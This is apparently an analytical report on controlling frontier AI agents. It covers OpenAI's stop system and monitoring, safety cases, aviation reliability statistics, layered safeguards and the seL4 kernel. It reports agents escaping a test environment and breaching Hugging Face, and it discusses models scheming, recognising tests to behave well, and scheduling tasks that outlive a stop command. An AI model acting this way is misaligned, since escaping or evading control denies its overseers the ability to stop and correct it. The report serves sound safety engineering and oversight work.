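OpenAI supported its confidence by looking back at a past incident. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's belief that the safeguards on its public products at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". If this is right, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own research. Kwon and Casper found the same imbalance in regulation.

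OpenAI later repeated the exercise with its expanded monitoring, replaying the recorded activity of the July agents. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been ample time to act. However, OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this breach, so the replay is better evidence that the system would catch a similar attack than that it would catch a different kind. The replay also did not test whether the agents would have been stopped promptly after the alert. The failed automatic stop of 20 September shows that this is not guaranteed.

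OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. On 5 November the company released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. If OpenAI had let no one use the model, those flaws might have remained for attackers to find.

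### A model held back

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Later that month it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. According to Exame, The Wall Street Journal reported that the successor had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI explained that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

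This is the clearest case of OpenAI's rules leading to a refusal, and it involved a commercially important product. It is still hard for outsiders to learn much from it, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. They can see that the company can refuse when the results are bad enough, but not how bad the results have to be.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now reviews models at each stage. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The model must then pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the company has not promised that either body will look at every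 one.

During research, OpenAI is not yet sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to behave as intended, and on controls built into the surrounding system. Some of this shift is unavoidable, since an agent that manages servers needs access to them. But alignment gives people no way to stop the model, so under the strict requirement, OpenAI would have to show that the remaining controls are enough even if alignment fails.

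A court may soon examine some of these judgements. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he also accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

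Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI but later withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy previously committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and centers on roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

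The argument for the change is based on competition. If the most careful developer stops while others continue, the technology still advances, and less careful companies gain customers and influence over how the industry works. A pause could then leave the world slightly worse off. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than its rivals, which every company is inclined to believe about itself.

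Critics reply that a pledge matters most when a rival is close behind, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already warned that industry standards could weaken if companies measure their risk relative to competitors. If each company may relax its standards when another does, a single lapse can spread to all of them. OpenAI's option to adjust its requirements raises the same problem.

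Later in the year, OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice and shelved a model, without any agreement from its competitors to do the same. This is some evidence that a leading company can pause alone, but the pauses lasted days or weeks. Anthropic's old pledge could have meant stopping for as long as the safeguards took to develop, possibly years, and no company has tried that.

OpenAI now wants a common rule as well. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour better. The limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 1 December, the company proposed that developers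 show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that adequate monitoring would be the first condition.

A perplexity threshold would be awkward to apply. Exame points out that companies calculate perplexity on different data, and that training after the initial stage can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

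### How outsiders rate the rules

Stelling, Murray and their co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Companies were weakest in several of the areas that matter most to the strict requirement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. Many used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored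 zero on involving internal auditors.

Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could do much better using methods already in practice. The gap was widest in governance, where steps such as appointing a risk officer or an auditor require no new science.

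The study acknowledges that its ratings measure written commitments, which companies may exceed or fail to meet, and that the scoring involves judgement. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's leading score applies to the older text. Other raters look more broadly at how companies behave. For example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas.

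Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague. California's SB-53 law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

### What a safety case contains

If a release rule requires sufficient safeguards, somebody has to show that they are sufficient. In several dangerous industries, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

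A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this aircraft can land safely with one engine". The claim has to include the conditions in which it holds, because a system that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. The author then explains why the claim follows from smaller claims that are easier to check, and supports each of those with evidence such as test results, design documents or maintenance records. The author must also address rebuttals, which are facts or possibilities that would make the claim false or mean that the evidence doesn't support it. An author who cannot answer a rebuttal has to add a safeguard, make a more modest claim or openly accept the remaining risk.

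People often skip the argument because the evidence seems sufficient without it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on the safety of critical systems, found an example in a published outline for AI, which attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. The reader has to guess why a model's failure on certain tests means that it could not succeed at anything else. Many engineers draw the whole structure as a diagram in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, which makes such missing steps easier to spot.

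### Can the server agent be stopped within one minute?

A small safety case could usefully draw on OpenAI's new stop system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The delay arises because this software temporarily stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed.

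Suppose the invented company builds a similar system for its server agent and wants to claim that "this agent can be stopped within one minute". The engineers must first decide whether "stopped" means that the model produces no more output or that nothing the agent set in motion is still running. They must also decide whether the minute starts when the agent makes a mistake, when a monitor notices it or when an engineer gives the command. They settle on the claim that within 60 seconds of an engineer's stop command, nothing is still acting on the agent's behalf on any company machine, even if one server has failed.

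They argue in four steps that cutting off the model's output and letting current actions finish will stop the agent, because it can act only through that output.

| Step | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The command reaches the stop system at once. | The stop system runs on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach. | Someone may later connect the two for convenience. |
| The model's output ends within 35 seconds. | The slowest of 1,000 timed trials took 35 seconds. | The trials may have missed a rare fault. |
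| Actions already under way end within another 20 seconds. | Every tool cuts off an action after 20 seconds. | An interrupted update may leave a machine unable to restart. |
| Nothing else continues to act for the agent. | Engineers searched the servers for scheduled tasks and found none. | The agent may have scheduled a task since the search. |

The times add up to 55 seconds, which leaves a margin of five seconds. The third rebuttal is about whether the stop is safe, not whether it is quick, so it needs a separate claim.

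The last step is the weakest. The engineers have measured or designed the other times, but here they rely on a search that was accurate on the day they made it and would miss a script the agent scheduled the next morning. More trials of the stop command would not help, because the command would work in every trial.

The engineers could strengthen the step by running every task the agent schedules under a single account, which the stop command would disable. They could then test whether the scheduled tasks end. Since the agent also opens accounts for new staff, they would have to prevent it from scheduling anything under those. Alternatively, they could claim only that the model's output ends within a minute. They have good evidence for this, but scheduled tasks could still be deleting a customer's files after the output ends.

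Even a sound case for the full claim would not cover the time before the stop command. Under the targets that OpenAI set in August, an alert might come 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something worrying, and staff might spend another 30 minutes checking it. An agent that stops within a minute of the command could still have had an hour to do harm, so the company would need a second safety case for detecting problems.

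### What the Nimrod safety case hid

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct.

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Ministry of Defence not long before. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and nobody had properly assessed the danger of fire around the duct. The ministry's project team signed off the work anyway, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to challenge it effectively.

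The deeper fault was that those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the safety case as a way of documenting this. They had little reason to look hard for a design flaw that had been there for decades. A long and orderly document then made the assumption look like a finding. In the server example, the last row of the table might become a line deep in the document that reads "further work required", and a busy manager would approve the agent because it has always stopped when asked.

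Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on finding dangers. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. A new name alone would probably not have helped much, because the Nimrod's assessors could have filled in a risk case just as carelessly.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that frontier AI companies may repeat this mistake, which engineers call "paper safety". Their main complaint is that most of the AI safety cases they examined begin at deployment, after the developer has finished the model. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but they trust an engine mainly because of the decisions they made while designing it. Feakins,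 Habli and Morgan think a safety case should start with the first design choices and continue until the system goes out of use.

They have other objections. Some AI researchers define the relevant hazards as harms involving billions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear whether the same fault matters when its effects are smaller. Some divide the safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, although a decision at one stage can create a danger at another. Some treat the company's safety culture as relevant only to weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that it matters more for stronger ones, because the less anyone understands a powerful model, the more safety depends on the people handling it.

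Feakins and colleagues propose keeping a log of hazards from the start, removing those that can be removed, reducing the rest, and naming a person who decides whether to accept what remains. They mention a training method that, according to OpenAI and the research company Apollo Research, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Somebody would have to take responsibility in writing for any scheming that remained. In Britain, regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues concede that this weighing becomes difficult if even a tiny chance of human extinction counts as an infinite harm.

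The comparison with aircraft is partly persuasive. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade has its shape, but nobody chose the billions of learned numbers inside a model, so an AI developer has fewer design decisions to cite and must rely more on tests. The developer still chooses the training data, the tools, the permissions and the route a stop command takes. Most of the important decisions about control mechanisms are ordinary engineering, and a developer could document them from the start.

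Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are worth writing for AI. He thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The Nimrod safety case supports his worry, since its team set out to confirm a conclusion. But developers who collect evidence without writing an argument can miss problems. In the server example, the engineers noticed the problem with scheduled tasks only because they had to write down why stopping the model would stop everything else.

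OpenAI has cautiously adopted safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alert system that pauses a run automatically. Because the guidelines apply during training, they partly answer the complaint about timing. However, they don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its process.

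On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, who will examine part of the argument. Apollo will investigate four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence if a model could plan against its developer without revealing this in its reasoning.

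The assessors' independence has limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how such removals affect its conclusions.

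## Aircraft control software and the limits of testing

The safety case for the server agent relied partly on 1,000 timed trials of its stop command. Aircraft engineers have argued for decades about how much such trials can establish, because some of their software has to be more reliable than any practical test could show.

### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation, a "catastrophic" failure is one that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. In a 1988 circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration asks that such failures be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this allows roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because all the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million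 and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

Such a strict target makes sense because a fleet flies for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system that only just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

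The requirement for a very low failure probability formally excludes software faults, and certifiers mostly check instead that developers followed approved practices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at an earlier paper, describe this as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody can prove it. They admit that some people called this description a caricature. But Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, conceded part of the point. According to *Design for validation*, he acknowledged that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

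### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵀ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e⁻ʳᵀ = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T.

A test of T hours without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour, because a higher rate would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time.

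For a rate of one in a billion, T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years. However, Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

A stop mechanism does nothing most of the time, so it needs a different measure, its failure probability per demand, which is the chance that it fails on one occasion when people need it. If that probability is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the same reasoning gives n ≈ 3/p. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take three weeks at one trial a minute. The 1,000 trials in the server company's safety case support a claim of only about 1 in 330.

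If the command fails once during the trials, the engineers could continue, but they would need about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim. More likely they will repair the fault, which leaves them with a different mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make software less reliable by any amount, so the cautious choice is to restart the count from zero.

Nuclear engineers have set much higher reliability targets for a similar device, the protection system that shuts down a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini report that the system at Sizewell B, a British power station, needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million each time it was called on, and that a later British design required 1 in a billion. To show by testing alone that the systems met these targets would take 30 million trials without a failure for Sizewell B and three billion for the later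 design.

### How much a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance that a system will keep working, as judged by an observer who starts with no opinion about it. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The observer can be 90% confident about only the next 111 hours.

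An observer may have evidence beyond the test record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a feasible test adds little when the reliability target is high. Someone who wants to be 50% confident that software will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially needs that confidence before the test begins.

A developer's earlier successes are also limited evidence that its next product will work. If a company has succeeded all n times it has used a method, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five models that all proved controllable, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this estimate is generous to an AI company, because the formula treats the next model as another trial of the same kind, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two software products are.

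Developers can try to gain confidence faster by finding and removing faults. This works well at first, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

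Butler and Finelli extrapolated this process to the aviation target. They took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a trend to the failure rate after each repair, and assumed the trend would continue. One program would have needed 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

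Butler and Finelli's calculations give much shorter test times for systems that rarely receive input. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so an hour of flight contains at least 36,000 chances to fail. If a system received one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall from over a million years to 16 months. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control. But these systems are a closer match for a stop command, which people may need only a few times a year, provided that each trial is quick. A trial that has to wait for a large agent to wind down its work safely could take many minutes.

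Computers have also become cheap enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought this had eased the purely statistical problem, but it left engineers more dependent on the simulator and on the program that checks the results. A fault in either could make a failing system appear to pass.

### How testing and understanding combine

Commercial aircraft are nevertheless very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers' confidence in them comes from more than testing, because the engineers understand almost completely how the critical parts work and can give reasons, in a safety case, why those parts contain no dangerous faults.

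Engineers can conclude more from a test if they already have good reason to believe the program is safe. Suppose they are 95% sure, before testing, that it has no dangerous faults. If they are right, it will never fail dangerously. If they are wrong, a test without a dangerous failure has probably ruled out the worst failure rates. Assuming the least favourable rate that remains, n hours without a dangerous failure give about a 96% chance of another 10n. An observer with no prior knowledge would have only even odds of another n.

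Bloomfield and Rushby combine this tenfold gain with gradual deployment. An airline flying only a few aircraft of a new type might need confidence in just the first 100,000 hours of flight, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support. Experience from the first year then supports flying a larger fleet in the second.

This resembles the staged release that OpenAI favours, but the aircraft engineers get their tenfold gain only if they have justified strong confidence beforehand. A developer that releases a model to find out whether it is safe starts with much less justified confidence. The record also applies to a particular design, so it would not automatically apply to a successor that the server agent installed.

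### Whether several layers help

If one safeguard can't meet the target, the obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, so that the failure of one makes the other no more likely to fail, both will fail on only one demand in a million.

Engineers have long relied on hardware parts failing independently, and use separate power supplies and electrical isolation to achieve this. For software, the usual method was to have different teams write programs from the same specification and put the programs' outputs to a vote. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently and run once a second, the group has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

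In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program, each written by different programmers, on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. According to Butler and Finelli, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, and the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Others later confirmed the result.

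Programs fail together partly because people make similar mistakes. But they can also fail together without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs handles every easy input correctly but fails on a tenth of the hard ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 1 input in a million. If their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both will fail on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

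The server company's layers could fail together in the same way. An AI monitor checks the agent's actions and an engineer approves each deletion, but both would find it hard to catch a harmful deletion that looks exactly like routine maintenance. If the monitor runs on a model similar to the agent's, the two may also share blind spots.

A reasonable amount of testing also cannot show that two very reliable safeguards fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli write that experiments on such systems can produce negative results "but never positive results".

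Extra layers are still worth having. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that different software versions used together can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than one. A developer can claim some benefit from a second safeguard, but needs a specific reason before multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities.

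### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where there is such a reason. They consider two safeguards, or "channels", either of which can bring a system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so its builders claim only that it is reliable. Channel B is so simple, and its builders have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may plausibly contain no faults.

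In the server example, channel A could be the AI monitor, which blocks deletions that look dangerous. Channel B could be a short conventional program that refuses every command to delete a backup. Suppose tests show that the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous backup deletions. Suppose also that, after careful analysis, the engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the short program has any fault.

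If channel B is perfect, no backup deletion gets past it, whatever the monitor does. If it isn't perfect, the engineers can assume the worst, that it fails every time the monitor fails. Both channels then fail on no more than

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of demands. The engineers may multiply here because 1 in 100 is not a failure rate. It is the chance that the program has a fault, and a program either has one or it doesn't. A hard demand can make both channels more likely to fail at once, but it can't make a perfect program imperfect. If the engineers knew only that channel B failed on 1 demand in 100, hard cases could again spoil the calculation.

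The engineers are unsure of both numbers, and whatever makes them wrong about one may make them wrong about the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose the company's work is equally likely to have been good or poor. The two figures are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 if it was good, and 19 in 10,000 and 19 in 1,000 if it was poor. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the two products is about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly double the earlier answer.

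The result also depends on channel B staying as its builders left it. If the agent can alter the short program, or reach the backups without going through it, the analysis no longer applies. The company therefore has to include the chance of tampering in its 1 in 100, or show separately that tampering is impossible. Mathematical proof can help to establish that a simple program is correct, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof may contain mistakes and that it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

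### Why AI strains these methods

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers can record what a flight computer receives and reproduce it in a test. The server agent's inputs include staff requests and whatever it finds on the machines, and its own earlier work keeps changing both.

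The agent also affects when people need the stop command. Suppose the command fails only during a maintenance job that takes about nine seconds a day. Engineers testing it at random moments would estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. But if the agent does its most dangerous work during those nine seconds, people will need the command mainly when it doesn't work. Here the overlap is accidental, but a system that chose when to act could create it on purpose, so engineers would have to test the worst moments as well as random ones.

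Models can also often recognise a test, as the Singapore Consensus warned. If the server agent recognised nine trials in ten and always cooperated in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials would be evidence of how it behaved when it did not recognise a test. Those 3,000 would support a claim of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The engineers could not reliably tell how many trials to discount.

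Whether an agent can recognise a test matters more for some control mechanisms than for others. A stop that lets the agent finish its current step relies on the agent's behaviour. A switch on separate hardware that cuts off the model's output should work the same way whether or not the agent has recognised a test, so successful trials of the switch are better evidence than successful trials of the stop.

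Aircraft makers understand their software well enough to test it for 10,000 hours instead of a billion. The biggest difficulty with AI is that nobody understands a model's weights that well. According to IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and safely in everything it does, and AI will need other arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby think systems built on machine learning may not qualify for the tenfold gain.

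### Guarding what nobody can verify

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI as little as possible. Engineers would surround it with conventional "guards", which are programs simple enough to analyse thoroughly. They would base the safety case on these guards, so they wouldn't have to explain how the AI works. For instance, an AI might fly an unmanned aircraft while an ordinary navigation system checks that the aircraft stays within a permitted area and takes over if it leaves.

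This works because a position is easy to check without AI. A guard for a self-driving car, however, needs to locate pedestrians, and conventional software can't detect them well enough. If the guard gets this information from the car's AI, it inherits the AI's mistakes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have received the same faulty information.

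For such cases they recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system provides the final guarantee. In a car, a second AI could watch for danger, with a simple emergency brake behind it. The second AI would count for little as a safety measure in itself, but it would make the brake's crude interventions rare enough for people to tolerate. Engineers can also simplify the safety system's task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

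The server company could use much of this. A conventional program can check whether a command targets a forbidden machine, because every machine has an exact name, but it can't easily check whether anyone still needs a file. So the company could guarantee that the agent never touches the payroll server, but to guarantee that the agent never deletes a file someone needs, it would have to forbid deletion altogether. Every firm guarantee of this kind limits what the agent can do.

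Bloomfield and Rushby are much less hopeful about general-purpose models. Developers of these models can't list the hazards in advance because they don't know what customers will use the models for, and a guard often lacks the context to judge a request. For example, a request to rewrite an essay may come from someone learning English or someone cheating. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and can set its own goals, and they look instead to research on aligning its goals with human ones. If they are right, a requirement for robust control before deployment would be hardest to meet for the systems that prompted it.

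### Whether a lower target would do

Few AI systems need to be as reliable as an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI pose no immediate threat to life and need only modest confidence, which well-designed tests might provide, especially when combined with carefully chosen training data and runtime checks. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that standards will therefore omit such measurements, and that developers who only follow the standards will miss chances to reduce risk.

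Littlewood and Strigini have objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, beyond which nobody can justify a claim about software. They argued only that each kind of evidence can support claims up to some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for. Some engineers they respect go further and reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, saying they waste resources and invite self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number.

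A sensible reliability target for a stop mechanism depends on how often people will need it and what happens if it fails. Suppose the server company sells its agent to 1,000 firms, and each has to stop it in an emergency twice a year. At 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the command will fail about once every five years. Most customers would probably accept that if a failure usually meant a few hours of restoring files from backups. They should not accept it if one failure could disable a country's hospitals, but testing for a target of 1 in 10 million would take 57 years of trials without a failure, at one a minute. Running trials in parallel would shorten the test, but only if the copies and their surroundings matched those in real use.

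When the evidence falls short of the target, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. A developer can deploy the system and admit that confidence in its safety is limited, leave it undeployed, or persuade society to accept a less demanding target, at least at first. They regard the last as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their tests can support. The strict requirement would remove the first option, but somebody would still have to choose the target.

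## The seL4 kernel: a control mechanism proved correct

Tests can support only modest claims about a control mechanism, so some engineers try to prove mathematically that one works. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that decides what every other program on a computer may access. Its designers proved that the code does what its specification requires, and later that no program running on it can alter data without authority. The US Air Force had asked for this kind of mechanism in 1972.

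### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main worry was a malicious user who was authorized to log in and could run his own programs, so guarding the building would not have been enough. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user was allowed to do.

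The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- it must be tamperproof;
- it must always be invoked, so that no attempt escapes the check;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the size requirement, nobody can know whether the mechanism meets the other two. Anderson also allowed no exemptions. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the mechanism and has to be tamperproof and small as well. If the server company lets its nightly backup job delete old files without the approval step, for example, the engineers must examine the backup job as carefully as the approval step and make sure the agent cannot edit it.

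Commercial computers of the time failed these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

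Anderson did not think that such attacks could ever show a system to be secure, because where one team of testers fails to break in, another might succeed. He also thought that adding protection to a system after it was built was unlikely to secure it. This suggests that an AI developer who builds an agent first and adds its off-switch later is unlikely to end up with a secure system.

### What the designers proved

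A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. For this reason, seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only a few basic services and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly. According to the seL4 Foundation, the team closed the last gap in the proof on 29 July 2009.

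The designers started with a specification, an exact account of how the kernel should respond to every request and interruption. They then had to prove that the code never does anything the specification forbids. The proof must show that if the kernel is in a state s that matches a state σ in the specification, and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If this holds for every possible step, it holds for sequences of any length.

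In the proof, the designers assumed that a program running on the kernel might do anything with the memory it can reach, so the result covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs alike. They did not have to guess which requests an attacker might try, as engineers do when they test a kernel.

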